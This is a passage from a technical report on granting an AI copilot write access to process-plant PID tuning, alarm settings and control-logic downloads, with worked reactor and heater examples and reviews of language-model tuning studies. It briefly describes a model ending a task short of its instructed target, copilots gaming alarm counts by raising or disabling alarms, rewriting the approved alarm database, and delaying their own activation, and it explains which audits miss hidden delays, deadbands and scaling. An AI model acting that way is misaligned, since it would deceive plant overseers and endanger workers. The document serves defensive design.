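So a permitted range for each parameter doesn't guarantee stability. If engineers had allowed any gain from 0.6 to 2.5 and any integral time from 2.5 to 20 minutes, all four rows of the table would have been permitted. They can fix this by choosing ranges whose worst combination is acceptable. For the heater, that is the highest gain with the shortest integral time. Capping the gain at 1.5 and keeping the integral time at 8 minutes or more leaves a gain margin of about 2.5 at that combination.

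Lowering the gain can also cause trouble when controlling a tank level. A level keeps rising or falling for as long as inflow and outflow differ, and Skogestad and Grimholt warn of slow oscillations when the integral time is too short on such a process. Under their rule, a lower gain needs a longer integral time. If someone cuts the gain to a tenth and leaves the integral time unchanged, the damping ratio falls from 1 to about 0.3. A copilot that saw the slow swings might attribute them to too much gain, cut the gain again and make them worse.

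A gain that is too low is also a problem on the heater, though a less noticeable one. *Model-Free PID Tuning by Step-Response Inspection* (2026) uses the fact that the total error after a disturbance depends on the integral time divided by the gain. If a drop in steam pressure takes 6 points of valve travel to correct, the original tuning accumulates 48 °C-minutes of error, roughly equivalent to being 10 °C off for five minutes. With a gain of 0.3, the total is 200 °C-minutes, equivalent to being 10 °C off for twenty minutes.

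These settings will be wrong if they are entered in units the controller doesn't use. If the heater's sensor spans 200 °C, a block that calculates in percent of span needs a gain of 2.5 to match 1.25% per °C. A block that measures integral time in seconds needs 600 for 10 minutes, and a copilot that entered 10 would make the loop unstable. The correct settings also depend on the form of the controller equation. In an example from Skogestad and Grimholt, an integral time of 2 and a derivative time of 1.2 in a series controller are equivalent to 3.2 and 0.75 in the textbook form.

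There is also a theoretical reason to treat tuning differently from setpoints. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey designs in which a language model acts as a slow supervisor over a fast controller, adjusting references, constraints or gains. If a call to the model fails, the controller keeps the last values. They treat a wrong answer as a disturbance of bounded size and argue that a loop that is stable with the right values will then stay close to where it should be. They present this argument as a design template, not a theorem, and it fits setpoints better than gains. A setpoint that is 5 °C too high disturbs the loop by a fixed amount, but a wrong gain multiplies the control error, so its effect grows with that error. In the last row of the table, the loop has lost the stability that the argument assumes.

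### When the process changes under the tuning

The heater's process gain depends on the feed rate. At 10 m³/h, which the plant might run during start-up, the same steam heats half as much liquid as at 20 m³/h, so each point of valve travel raises the temperature by 4 °C instead of 2 °C. As the last column of the table shows, the original tuning is still stable at this lower feed rate, but by a thin margin. The two tunings with a single change are stable at full feed but unstable here.

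The real margin could be even lower, because slower-moving liquid also takes longer to pass through the heater. If the dead time and time constant doubled along with the process gain, the original tuning would have a gain margin of about 1.4. Even in normal running, a feed of 15 m³/h cuts the margin from 3.14 to about 2.4. Tuning that a copilot tests at high throughput can work well there and still make the loop oscillate at the next start-up.

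Changing the mode of one loop can also change the process gain of another. Suppose a tank blends equal flows of hot and cold water. One controller moves the hot valve to hold the total flow, and another moves the cold valve to hold the temperature. With the temperature controller in manual, adding 1 m³/h of hot water raises the total flow by 1 m³/h. In automatic, the temperature controller adds 1 m³/h of cold water to compensate, so the total rises by 2 m³/h. An operator who switches the temperature controller from manual to automatic therefore doubles the flow loop's process gain.

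Engineers measure the interaction between loops with the relative gain, which is the process gain with the other loops in manual divided by the gain with them in automatic. It is 0.5 in the blending tank and 1 where the loops don't interact. Shu, Chen and Li (2026), in *Numbers Beat Words*, simulated four connected tanks with two pumps, where the relative gain for the obvious pairing of pumps and levels was −0.06. The minus sign means that the effect of a controller's action would reverse once the other loop was running, so they paired each pump with the level it mainly moves, which has a relative gain of 1.06 in the same data.

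That looks nearly free of interaction, but the relative gain describes only the plant after it has settled. The two levels also had to move in opposite directions at the same time. Standard tuning of each loop separately scored 28.6 on a combined measure of level error and pump movement, where lower is better, while leaving the pumps alone scored 22.7. Checking one loop at a time would miss this problem.

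### Ways to limit a tuning write

Letting the copilot write only $\tau_c$ would be a better restriction than setting a range for each parameter. Skogestad (2006), in *Tuning for Smooth PID Control with Acceptable Disturbance Rejection*, describes $\tau_c$ as the SIMC method's one tuning parameter, so the controller could calculate the gain and integral time from it. The lower bound on $\tau_c$ would be the dead time, 2 minutes.

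The disturbances set the upper bound on $\tau_c$. The gain must be at least the valve movement needed to correct the worst disturbance, divided by the largest acceptable temperature error. If those are 6 points and 10 °C, the lowest gain is 0.6 and the longest $\tau_c$ is about 6.3 minutes. Every $\tau_c$ between the lower and upper bounds is stable on the heater as measured, and the dangerous combination of settings can no longer be chosen.

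| Limit | Where it would run | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Range for each parameter | In the controller, in logic that checks each write | Bad combinations, unless the worst corner is safe, and changes in the process |
| One adjustable speed, $\tau_c$ | In the controller, with the process numbers locked | Changes in the process |
| Choice among tested tuning sets | In the controller, with the measured feed selecting the group | Conditions that nobody tested |
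| Margin calculated before acceptance | In the controller for a simple loop, otherwise on a server the copilot can't write to | Errors in the stored model, and other loops |
| Automatic reversal when the loop oscillates | In the controller, watching the error | Sluggish tuning, and all the harm before detection |

Choosing among tested tuning sets is a form of gain scheduling, in which the controller changes its tuning with the operating conditions. The heater might use a gain of 1.25 at a feed of 20 m³/h and 0.6 at 10 m³/h, each paired with a slower alternative. The feed measurement should determine which pair is available, so that the copilot can only choose between the normal and slower sets for the current feed. If the copilot could choose the pair, it could apply the full-feed tuning at half feed. The thresholds for switching up and down also need a gap between them, or the tuning will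 keep changing when the feed hovers near the boundary.

This is probably the best default for an important loop. The drawback is that an engineer has to test every set on the real heater, and the results go out of date as the heater fouls.

A margin check lets the copilot propose any tuning values and rejects those that fail on a stored model. It has to calculate both margins, for the reason the table shows. It should also accept the gain and integral time as a pair, because a controller that receives them one at a time briefly runs an unchecked combination of old and new values.

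The harder problem is getting a model that holds across feed rates. If the process gain may double, a margin of 1.7 at low feed requires 3.4 at full feed, and the check would reject even the SIMC tuning. The engineers would have to accept a controller gain of 1.15 or store a model for each feed range. Some plants have no usable model. *A Modular State-Machine Based Event PID Controller* (2026) reports that the team could not carry gains over from simulation to the experiments because it had no deterministic model of the real system.

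A plant can measure the margins instead. In *Modified Relay Feedback Approach for Controller Tuning*, Jeng, Huang and Lin estimate both margins on an existing loop by adding a relay that switches back and forth, making the loop oscillate by a small, controlled amount. They demonstrated the method in simulation. It needs no stored model, but it disturbs the process, and the estimates hold for the conditions during the test.

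Automatic reversal restores the last approved tuning when the error keeps crossing zero by more than the noise. It also needs no model. On the unstable heater, however, waiting for three full swings takes over half an hour, and the count can't start until something disturbs the loop. A sticking steam valve can also make the temperature oscillate, and the reversal then undoes a tuning change that didn't cause the problem. The restored tuning may no longer suit the plant. At half feed, the original tuning has a margin of only 1.57. After a reversal, the controller should block further tuning writes until an engineer has investigated, or the copilot may write the same numbers again.

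The fixed rule in *Model-Free PID Tuning by Step-Response Inspection* avoids the wait by deliberately disturbing the loop. It starts from cautious settings, limits each to a bounded multiple of its starting value, and runs a step test at every iteration before raising or cutting the gains. On the heater, a small setpoint step right after each tuning write would show the operator within an hour behavior that might otherwise stay hidden for weeks. The step can't show how the loop behaves at a different feed.

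### Language models that tune PID loops

Most published trials of language models as tuners are simulations. *Agentic AI for Real-Time Adaptive PID Control of a Servo Motor* (Arif and Rahim, 2025) reports an exception, in which two OpenAI models retuned a small laboratory motor while it ran. o3-mini decided whether tuning was needed, and GPT-4.1-mini read the error measurements and wrote new gains to a control program that ran 500 times a second. GPT-4.1-mini followed step-by-step tuning instructions in some runs and chose gains without them in others.

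Both versions reduced the average error, and the gains always stayed inside the permitted ranges. But those ranges were part of the models' instructions. The only hard limit Arif and Rahim describe is in the control program, which clipped the motor voltage to 8 volts in either direction. The results also varied between runs, and three guided runs on the same motor ended with proportional gains of 0.34, 0.13 and 0.24. In one of them the model reported a final error of about 0.21, although it was instructed to continue until the error was below 0.05. About one unguided run in ten ended without a final tuning.

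The test used a desktop motor, which can shake for a minute without hurting anyone. Its starting gain was so low that almost any increase would have helped, and Arif and Rahim did not compare the models with a conventional autotuner.

*A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (Shou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test in simulation. The test used 200 simple process models with dead time, each given a deliberately bad controller, and allowed up to eight attempts to fix each controller. An attempt passed if the response settled with less than 15% overshoot and less than 1% remaining error.

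| Model | Passed on the first attempt | Passed within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 77% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 71% | 83% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained for the task | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, fully trained for the task | 94% | 95% |

For a copilot that writes to a live loop, the first column matters most, because each failed attempt would have run on the plant. The two large models failed on the first attempt in 29% and 43.5% of cases. The small model did far better after it was trained on 40,000 simulated examples and then with rewards for stability and performance, but its training examples and the test came from the same kinds of process model. Shou and colleagues write that the benchmark doesn't establish readiness for a plant, since it leaves out valve limits, sensor noise and errors in the process model. They recommend keeping an independent check on every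 proposed tuning.

In all four loops that Shou and colleagues show in detail, a tuning rule from the same family as SIMC had a lower total error than either large language model, but the rule used the exact process model, which the language models did not have. Shu and colleagues made a comparison without that advantage, on a simulated chemical reactor with one loop. Tuning from a standard relay test gave an error of 0.106, close to the best possible 0.102, while a language model's tuning gave 0.162.

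On the four-tank plant, Shu and colleagues' language model did no better than separate tuning until they gave it measurements of how the pumps affected each tank's level. With those measurements, it reached an objective value of 16.9 (lower is better), and a numerical optimizer starting from its answer reached 12.0. An older method that fits the controller to a single recorded experiment, followed by the same optimizer, reached 11.1 without a language model.

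Some of the models' success came from the prompts. Shu and colleagues found that a sample answer, included only to show the required format, hinted at the unequal gains the model kept proposing. After they made the sample neutral, the model still beat separate tuning but no longer reliably reached that solution. In the study by Shou and colleagues, 25 of the untrained small model's 31 successes were exact copies of gains from the examples in its prompt. When it failed, it proposed the same numbers in every later attempt. An engineer testing a copilot should therefore include loops that look nothing like the examples in its prompt.

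Smaller demonstrations support the same conclusion. In *When control meets large language models* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 proposed gains for a simulated plant in a single step, and the response overshot by about 20%, which would have failed the 15% test. Shou and colleagues also describe a 2026 water-tank study in which a language model couldn't control the tank directly. It improved the response when it only adjusted a PID controller's gains, but its changes became irregular when the sensor drifted. Ares-Milian, Provan and Quinones-Grueiro used language models at an earlier stage, to choose which valve or pump should control which level in a family of tank benchmarks and in what order to tune the loops. That work happens before any live write, so an engineer has time to review it.

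The settings a copilot tries during tuning matter as much as the ones it settles on. *AgenticControl* (2025) tunes a simulated motor over as many as 30 iterations, and when its instructions call for exploration, they tell the model to try values near the limits of the permitted ranges early on. This is sensible in a simulation, but on the feed heater, where the ranges allow a gain of up to 2.5 and an integral time down to 2.5 minutes, it could put that unstable combination on the live loop within the first few writes.

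## Alarm and configuration changes

A bad tuning write eventually makes the temperature swing, which an operator can see. Most alarm and configuration writes change what people see on the screen or what other limits mean without moving the valve, so an operator looking at a steady 165 °C has no reason to suspect a problem.

### Limits, delays, deadbands and priorities

ISA-18.2, the US standard on alarm management, defines an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response. Emerson's *Alarm Management for DeltaV* says that a notification an operator can silence and then ignore isn't an alarm under that definition. The purpose of an alarm limit is to give the operator time to respond.

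Suppose half of the example reactor's cooling fails and the temperature rises by a steady 0.5 °C a minute. With the alarm at 185 °C, the operator has 20 minutes before the trip at 195 °C. If a copilot raises the alarm limit to 192 °C, the operator has 6. An operator who needs 5 minutes to find the cause and another 8 to have someone open a bypass valve can prevent the trip only with the alarm at 185 °C. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), makes it a basic principle that alarm levels should give operators time to carry out their response before the condition escalates.

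A delay can shorten the warning as much as a higher limit can. Alarm blocks often wait a few seconds before sounding so that brief spikes don't set them off. The block described in Rockwell Automation's *Analog Alarm (ALMA)* accepts a delay of up to 2,147,483,647 milliseconds, nearly 25 days. On the example reactor, a 14-minute delay leaves the operator 6 minutes, the same as raising the limit to 192, but the screen still shows a limit of 185.

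The deadband is the distance a measurement must fall back before the alarm clears. It prevents chattering, in which an alarm switches on and off repeatedly as a noisy signal hovers near the limit. The alarm at 185 °C clears at 184 °C with a deadband of 1 °C, but only below 160 °C with a deadband of 25 °C. Because the reactor runs at 165 °C, the wider deadband would keep the alarm active for weeks of normal operation after it first sounded, and operators would get no new signal the next time the reactor overheated. Rockwell's block accepts any deadband smaller than the gap between the low and high alarms, so it would accept a 25 °C deadband with a low alarm at 145 °C.

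The same block requires the alarm limits to be in order, with the high alarm below the high-high alarm. That check doesn't compare the limits with the trip, which is in another system. A high alarm at 192 passes if the high-high alarm is at 193, for example.

Priority affects how prominent an alarm is, but not when it sounds. Rockwell's priorities run from 1 to 1,000 and don't change how the controller processes an alarm, but operators can sort and filter their alarm list by them. If a copilot lowers the reactor alarm from 900 to 100, the alarm still goes off at 185 °C, but it may appear below thirty others or be hidden by a filter. Raising too many priorities also makes important alarms harder to notice. Siemens' *Improving alarm management with ISA-18.2* (2014) repeats the standard's recommendation that no more than 5% of alarms have high priority.

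### Shelving and suppression

ISA-18.2 distinguishes three ways to hide an alarm, as Siemens explains:

- Shelving hides an alarm for a preset time, usually because an operator asked for it.
- Suppression by design hides an alarm when the state of the plant makes it irrelevant, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that somebody has switched off.
- An alarm that is out of service stays hidden during maintenance until somebody brings it back.

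*The Alarm Shelving eBook*, from the safety consultancy exida, notes that ISA-18.2 requires control systems to offer shelving because nuisance alarms overload operators and lead them to ignore other alarms. Shelving is the easiest of the three to limit, since a shelved alarm returns by itself. Rockwell's suppress command has no time limit, so the alarm stays hidden until an operator or program reverses the command.

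At 0.5 °C a minute, the example reactor takes an hour to heat from 165 °C to its trip temperature, so shelving the high alarm for even an hour could hide the entire rise.

### How a wrong scale takes the reactor to 247.5 °C

The block converts the temperature signal to degrees with its own copy of the sensor's range, 0 to 300 °C. Suppose a copilot changes that copy to 0 to 200 °C, perhaps because an old document lists a different sensor, and nobody touches the sensor itself. From then on,

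$$T_{\text{real}} = \frac{300}{200}\,T_{\text{block}} = 1.5\,T_{\text{block}}$$

When the reactor is at 165 °C, the block now reads 110 °C. On a device that accepts scaling changes only while the block is out of service, the loop isn't controlling the reactor during the change. When someone returns the block to automatic with a setpoint of 165 °C, the reactor appears to be 55 °C too cold, so the cooling valve closes. Even if the block's output doesn't jump, the integral term alone closes the valve from 40% open in under four minutes.

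The error reaches zero only when the block reads 165 °C, and by then the reactor is at 247.5 °C, well above the vessel's design limit of 220 °C. The setpoint never left its permitted range of 150 to 180 °C, but those limits now correspond to actual temperatures of 225 and 270 °C. The alarm set at 185 °C now sounds when the reactor reaches 277.5 °C.

The block may well accept all this, because the allowed range for setpoint limits moves with the scale. Rockwell Automation's *PLC-5 Fieldbus Solutions for Integrated Architecture User Manual* (2002) also gives the 10% margin for the low limit, so the allowed range now runs from −20 to 220, and both 150 and 180 are still valid entries.

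A trip with its own sensor and scaling would stop the reactor at a real 195 °C, when the operator's screen would show 130 °C. The operator would have had no high-temperature alarm, and would then see the safety system shut down a reactor that looked 35 °C too cold. The operator would naturally conclude that the trip was false, and might restart the plant with the same wrong scale. If the trip instead used the temperature from the DCS block, it would not activate until the displayed temperature reached 195 °C, which is a real 292.5 °C.

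An operator would have a good chance of noticing a reading that suddenly drops by 55 °C, but a smaller scaling error is easier to miss. With a range of 0 to 290 °C, the reading drops from 165 to 159.5 °C, the loop brings it back to 165, and the reactor settles at a real 170.7 °C. The alarm then sounds at a real temperature of about 191.4 °C, even though nobody changed its setting, which leaves the operator 7 minutes at 0.5 °C a minute instead of 20. Engineers could catch both errors with an alarm that sounds when the DCS and safety system readings differ by more than, say, 3 °C. This requires the safety system to send its reading to the DCS without accepting writes in return.

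### Setpoint limits, permitted modes and shedding options

Raising the high setpoint limit has no effect until someone requests a setpoint above 180 °C. Most other settings that govern the loop also have no effect until another write or a failure occurs.

| Change | Effect at once | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| High setpoint limit lowered from 180 to 160 °C while the setpoint is 165 | None if the block checks only new entries, otherwise the setpoint drops to 160 | The operator can't return to 165 |
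| Remote out added to the permitted modes | None | A program can move the cooling valve directly |
| Manual removed from the permitted modes | None | The operator can't hold the cooling valve open by hand |
| Shedding timeout set to 0 | None | After a crash, the loop stays on the program's last setpoint |
| Shedding changed from automatic to manual | None | When the program fails, the valve stays where it is |

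These changes are hard to trace because their effects can appear months later. If a copilot set the shedding timeout to 0 in March and crashed in June, an investigator would naturally start with what happened in June.

### The ISA-18.2 life cycle

ISA-18.2 sets out a cycle that keeps alarm settings from drifting. The international standard, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), grew out of it and follows the same cycle. A plant first writes down its rules for alarms and lists candidate alarms. Next, in rationalization, a team tests each candidate against the rules and discards those that need no response. For the rest, it records the limit, the priority, the consequence of doing nothing, the operator's action and the time available. These records form the master alarm database, the plant's list of approved alarms and settings.

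For the example reactor, the database entry might list a high alarm at 185 °C, a likely cause (lost cooling), a response (cut the feed and open the bypass valve) and a response time of 20 minutes. If a copilot raises the alarm limit to 192 °C, the listed response time is no longer correct. Operators may still see the old figure during an alarm, because Emerson's software can show the database's causes and responses as help text.

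Later stages cover design, testing, operator training, maintenance, monitoring and audits. Management of change applies throughout, and US law separately requires it at plants with large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals. As Emerson describes the standard, engineers may enter an alarm change in the control system only after approval, but plants can set a lighter review for changes that have little effect on operations.

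The standard's target for unauthorized alarm changes is zero, and plants were missing it long before anyone proposed AI. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) lists settings that change from one operator to the next among common alarm problems, and attributes them to missing management-of-change procedures. The alarm database may also be poorly maintained. *The importance and role of Management of Change in alarm rationalisation* (Brown, 2015) describes the usual "database" as a set of spreadsheets in different formats, with no record of who changed which cell. Brown's company sells database software, so he has a commercial interest in describing it this way.

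### Automatic comparison and restoration

A plant can automatically check its running alarm settings against the approved ones. exida's *Alarm system auditing and enforcement* describes two reports built into DeltaV since version 13.3. One takes a snapshot of the controllers' alarm settings, which engineers can compare with the master alarm database. The other lists differences between the controllers and the engineering station. Enforcement writes the approved values back.

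Comparing configurations reveals a changed value however it was written, which matters for a copilot because its writes may leave no other trace. Siemens wants every change made at an operator's screen recorded with the time, the old and new values and the person responsible. But DeltaV users report that the system doesn't record writes made through OPC by default.

If a copilot moves the limit to 192 at 8 a.m. and the comparison runs at 2 a.m. the next day, the reactor runs for 18 hours with a 6-minute warning. After restoring the limit once, the plant should block further writes from the copilot, as it should after reversing a tuning change.

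Routine comparisons also skip many settings. The DeltaV reports cover the limit, the priority and whether the alarm is enabled. According to exida, each alarm has more than ten attributes, and tools normally leave out the rest because reading them loads the network and adds to licensing costs. A 14-minute delay or a 25-degree deadband would probably go unnoticed until someone ran a fuller comparison from an exported configuration. Scaling isn't an alarm setting, so even a complete alarm audit could miss incorrect scaling that makes all of a reactor's readings wrong. Engineers would have to add the scaling, setpoint limits, permitted modes and shedding options to the comparison.

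Restoration works only if the approved values are correct. If the copilot can write to the master alarm database, it can change 185 to 192 there, and the enforcement software will install the new value. The copilot's access to the database therefore needs to be read-only. The database also needs to be up to date, because restoration would otherwise undo legitimate changes that nobody had recorded.

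The control system's configuration files are a weaker reference, because run-time changes can end up in them. According to documentation from the industrial software company AVEVA, an alarm server that starts while its partner is running checks whether the run-time values are newer than the compiled project. If they are, it saves them to its configuration files. It makes this comparison for all alarms together, so one recent change could apparently cause it to save many unreviewed values as well.

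### Alarms that a safety analysis counts on

When a plant calculates how often an accident could happen, it may assume that an operator will respond to a particular alarm and prevent some of the accidents. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* tells inspectors to expect more documentation, training, testing and maintenance for these "highly managed alarms" than for ordinary ones. The plant may claim that such an alarm reduces the risk by a factor of up to 10. If it claims more, HSE classes the alarm, together with the operator's response, as a safety instrumented system.

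Suppose the example reactor's cooling fails once every 10 years, and the analysis assumes that the operator's response to the 185 °C alarm prevents nine trips out of ten. The trip then has to act once every 100 years. If it fails one time in 100, the reactor overheats about once in 10,000 years. Moving the alarm to 192 °C leaves the operator six minutes to respond. The industry guideline cited by Akintoye and Harrow requires 20 to 30 minutes before an alarm counts as protection, so the plant can no longer claim the tenfold reduction in trips. The trip may then have to act every 10 years, and the estimated frequency of an overheated vessel rises tenfold to once in 1,000 years, although the reactor runs exactly as before.

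HSE counts the sensor, the alarm display, the operator's action and the equipment that carries it out as parts of one function. Rescaling a temperature signal therefore changes a safety function even if every alarm setting stays the same. A copilot should have no write access to any part of that function.

A plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator's response to a control system alarm, according to 1997 HSE advice quoted in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*.

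### Petromidia and the case for AI help

Leaving a bad alarm system alone is dangerous too. Siemens reports that operators in many control rooms get an average of one alarm a minute, compared with a recommended one or two every ten minutes. According to a standard reference work quoted in the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011), operators then stop trusting the system, disregard many of its signals and may even disable the devices that send them.

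Software suits the repair work because most alarms usually come from a few measurement points, which a program can find in the event log far faster than a person can. According to Siemens, 10 to 20 points may produce up to 80% of alarms. In July, Emerson (2026) reported that alarms at Petromidia, Romania's largest refinery, had fallen from more than 2 million a month, or about 46 a minute, to fewer than 50,000 a month. Emerson's AgileOps software ranked the worst alarms and showed how they behaved in steady running, start-up and upsets. Refinery staff then checked proposed changes to limits, priorities and suppression against plant data.

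All of these figures come from the vendor. In its summary of the project, Emerson (2026) reports a new rate of about 3.5 alarms per operator every ten minutes and describes it as within recommended limits. However, the guideline quoted on the same page allows only one in steady operation, and the ISA-18.2 table in Emerson's own white paper lists an average of about two as the most an operator can manage. The improvement is still very large, but the rate at Petromidia exceeds both limits.

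Emerson doesn't describe AgileOps as AI, so the project is evidence for automated analysis followed by human review, not for letting a copilot write alarm settings. The refinery gives software more authority over unit settings than over alarms. Alarm changes went through engineering teams, but according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery*, a separate control program recalculates the best unit settings every minute, and operators no longer adjust temperatures, pressures and flows by hand.

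A language model could plausibly draft the written part of alarm rationalization. Brown estimates that one rationalization project can involve tens of thousands of changes to alarms and their parameters, and each alarm that stays needs a written cause, consequence and response. Emerson already sells a service in which a specialist drafts these entries and the plant's team only reviews them. A copilot would need only read access to produce the same draft.

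The number of alarms would be a poor target for a copilot, because raising the reactor's alarm limit from 185 to 192 °C lowers the count and disabling the alarm lowers it further. Emerson attributes most of Petromidia's reduction in alarms to fewer nuisance alarms but published nothing on whether any useful warnings now come later. Engineers can check for such delays by replaying past upsets with the proposed settings and measuring the warning time in each, but this requires a long record. Petromidia used to keep alarm history for four or five days and now keeps nearly two months, which may still contain few serious upsets.

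During an upset, a copilot may not need authority to change alarms. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, tested language models on a simulated chemical plant. The models could read the alarm settings, but they could act only through bounded setpoint changes, ready-made control components, approved procedures and shutdown. With Claude Sonnet 5 at high reasoning effort, the plant stayed within its hard limits in all 39 runs, including 15 where it tripped when only the ordinary controls were used. A fixed rule table with the same information and checks avoided trips equally well, so the permitted actions may explain the result more than the model does. None of the runs required changing an alarm setting. Alarms also trigger the model in Alhazmi's design, so a model that could change alarm limits could delay its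 own activation.

### Which changes could have bounds

Tightening an alarm is the best candidate for limited write access. Lowering the reactor's high alarm from 185 to 182 °C gives the operator 26 minutes to respond instead of 20. But overshoot and noise can take the reading 5 °C above the setpoint, so an alarm at 182 °C could go off during normal operation if the setpoint was above 177 °C. The controller would have to check the setpoint before accepting the change, and restore the alarm to 185 °C if someone later raised the setpoint above 177 °C.

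A copilot that could only tighten alarm limits would also leave every mistake in place until an engineer fixed it. A simpler rule is to let the copilot move the limit in either direction between 182 and the approved 185, with the 185 stored where the copilot can't change it. Engineers should also cap how many alarms it can tighten at once. A hundred slightly tighter alarms might be harmless on a quiet day but flood the operator in the next upset.

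Short shelving from a list is the other reasonable case, and products already have most of the parts:

- Emerson's *DeltaV AgileOps Alarm Shelving* (2024) offers separate shelving lists for different user roles, and exclusion lists for alarms that need more protection. The reactor's high temperature alarm belongs among the exclusions.
- Rockwell's alarm block stores a maximum shelving time. According to Rockwell Automation's *Shelve an alarm*, a designer changes that maximum with the engineering software, which the copilot shouldn't be able to use.
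- In Rubicon Water's *Configuring Alarm Shelving*, the maximum counts from the moment somebody first shelved the alarm, so extending the period can't get around it.

A copilot could still shelve an alarm again each time it returns. A plant might therefore let it shelve each alarm only once a shift, for 15 minutes, and show the operator everything it has shelved. Shelving a chattering alarm from a broken level gauge in a spare tank is useful and carries little risk. Shelving two alarms that back each other up, such as cooling flow and cooling pressure, could hide a failure completely, so the list of permitted alarms has to rule out shelving both at once.

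Small deadbands and delays can also have bounds. A 30-second delay gives the operator 30 seconds less warning. Plant staff can also prepare complete sets of alarm settings for start-up, normal running and shutdown. Emerson's AgileOps Dynamics already writes such sets when its logic detects a change of state. A copilot could suggest which set applies, but the choice should depend on measurements, because using the start-up set during normal running might remove the most important alarms.

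An engineer could let the copilot loosen the limit to any value up to 187 °C, which still leaves 16 minutes if the temperature rises at 0.5 °C a minute. After a total loss of cooling, the temperature rises twice as fast, which leaves only 8 minutes. If the rationalization team accepts 187 °C, it should enter that limit in the database instead of leaving the decision to the copilot. There is no safe way to grant partial authority to disable an alarm or suppress it indefinitely.

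Permitted modes and shedding options aren't quantities, so changes to them can't be confined to a range. Each mode added to the permitted list gives some program or person a new way to control the valve, and an engineer should approve each addition individually. Setpoint limits are numbers, but a copilot that can widen them can set the bounds on its own setpoint changes.

The only correct scaling is the range of the installed sensor, so letting a copilot vary it within limits would permit errors. A copilot can still compare the range in each block with the sensor's own record and send mismatches to an engineer, who can check the instrument before changing anything.

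## Control-logic downloads

A logic download can replace every setting in a controller and the program that uses them, whereas an alarm or configuration write changes one stored setting.

Most published work on AI-written control code concerns programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that run machines and many process units. Much like a DCS controller, a PLC repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs. Engineers call each pass a scan.

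### From the edit to the first scan

A download usually goes through six steps:

1. An engineer edits the program in the project, which is the copy on the engineering station. Nothing changes in the plant.
2. The engineering software compiles the program, translating it into code the controller can run. It rejects mistakes such as an undeclared variable.
3. The engineer compares the project with the program in the controller. This can reveal a change that a colleague made directly on the controller and that the download would erase.
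4. The software transfers the new program.
5. The controller initializes the program by giving each variable a starting value.
6. The new program runs its first scan, reading the sensors and moving the valves.

The comparison is the only step that an engineer in a hurry can skip, because the rest of the download works without it.

Rockwell Automation's *Deploy a project to a controller* describes the transfer for FactoryTalk Design Studio, the company's cloud-based engineering software. The software can load a project only if a physical switch on the controller is set to REM (remote), rather than RUN or PROG. It then lists any problems on the target controllers. Errors block the load, while warnings are problems that the software can fix if the user approves. One such fix is clearing a major fault, so a user who approves every fix just to get through the list may clear a fault that needed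 investigation.

After the transfer, the controller stays in Program mode, in which it doesn't run its control program. Somebody has to go online with each controller in turn and switch it to Run. The delay is a nuisance on a plant with several controllers, but it creates a point where a person can intervene, as the joint guidance of December 2025 recommends for AI that updates control logic.

### Full downloads, partial downloads and online edits

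Engineers don't always replace the whole program. Products differ in the details, but the usual pattern is this:

| | Full download | Partial download | Online edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The whole program | Selected blocks or modules | A few lines or connections |
| What the controller does meanwhile | Usually stops running its program | Keeps running the other modules | Keeps running the program |
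| Usually kept | Values that the product or the engineer has chosen to preserve | Everything in the untouched modules | Nearly all live values |
| Usually reset | Timers, sequence steps, integral terms and other memory | The memory of the reloaded modules | The memory of newly added blocks |

An online edit takes effect on the next scan without a restart, so it causes the least disruption but also gives the least warning.

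Vendors have gradually made downloads keep more of what is already in the controller. Drives and Controls' *New Rockwell Automation Studio 5000 Logix Designer Software Release Enhances Productivity* (2020) reports that version 33 of Rockwell's older engineering software added a feature that keeps live controller values when engineers change a project offline and download it. Without such a feature, a download can replace current setpoints with old ones from the project, as it can on DeltaV under some settings.

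Some of the stored values that a download can erase help protect the plant. A latch is a stored yes or no, such as a record that the reactor overheated and must not restart until somebody resets the latch. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes a copilot tried on a small machine that sorts colored discs. In the sample session, the engineer triggers the deployment, chooses to delete latches and variable status, and starts the PLC. Deleting them is sensible on a disc sorter, but on the example reactor it could remove the record that blocks a restart. It could also reset the counter of hours above 175 °C, so that a cooling coil with 190 of its 200 hours used would appear to have all 200 left.

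Keeping every value can be wrong too. If the old start-up sequence was at step 4 and the new version adds a step before that point, the saved step number now refers to a different action.

### A correct program that starts the valve at 0%

Suppose the cooling water is warm and the example reactor needs its cooling valve 45% open to stay at 165 °C. When the temperature is at its setpoint, the entire 45% comes from the integral term, which the controller has built up over time. A copilot writes an improved temperature loop with the right sensor, valve, limits and tuning. An engineer loads it, and the new block starts its integral term at 0.

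On the first scan the error is still zero, so the block sends 0% to the valve and the cooling stops. The reactor then warms by about 1 °C a minute, and the valve opens only as the error grows. After five minutes, the reactor is nearly 5 °C too hot and the valve is about 5% open. After ten minutes, the reactor is more than 8 °C too hot and still warming, with the valve at about 12%.

To avoid this, the block has to read the actual valve position $v_0$ and calculate a matching integral term:

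$$I_0 = v_0 - K e_0$$

where $K$ is the gain and $e_0$ the error at the moment of loading. Here that gives $I_0 = 45$, and the valve doesn't move. Standard PID blocks can usually do this, but only if the program connects the valve position to them and the controller doesn't overwrite the result with a stored starting value.

A code reviewer could easily miss the problem, because 0% is a good starting position for the valve on a cold reactor with no feed and is wrong only when the plant is already running. Undoing the download can make matters worse, because if the old program also starts from zero, reloading it closes the valve a second time.

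### Why a clamp in the same program can't bound a download

A clamp in the running program keeps the temperature setpoint between 150 and 180 °C, whatever value a copilot requests. A copilot that can download logic can replace that program with one that may lack that protection. The new program could omit the clamp, keep it but connect the PID block to the unclamped request, or write to the cooling valve from a second place later in the scan, overriding the earlier value. Locking the clamp's source code doesn't help, because the new program can stop using the clamp.

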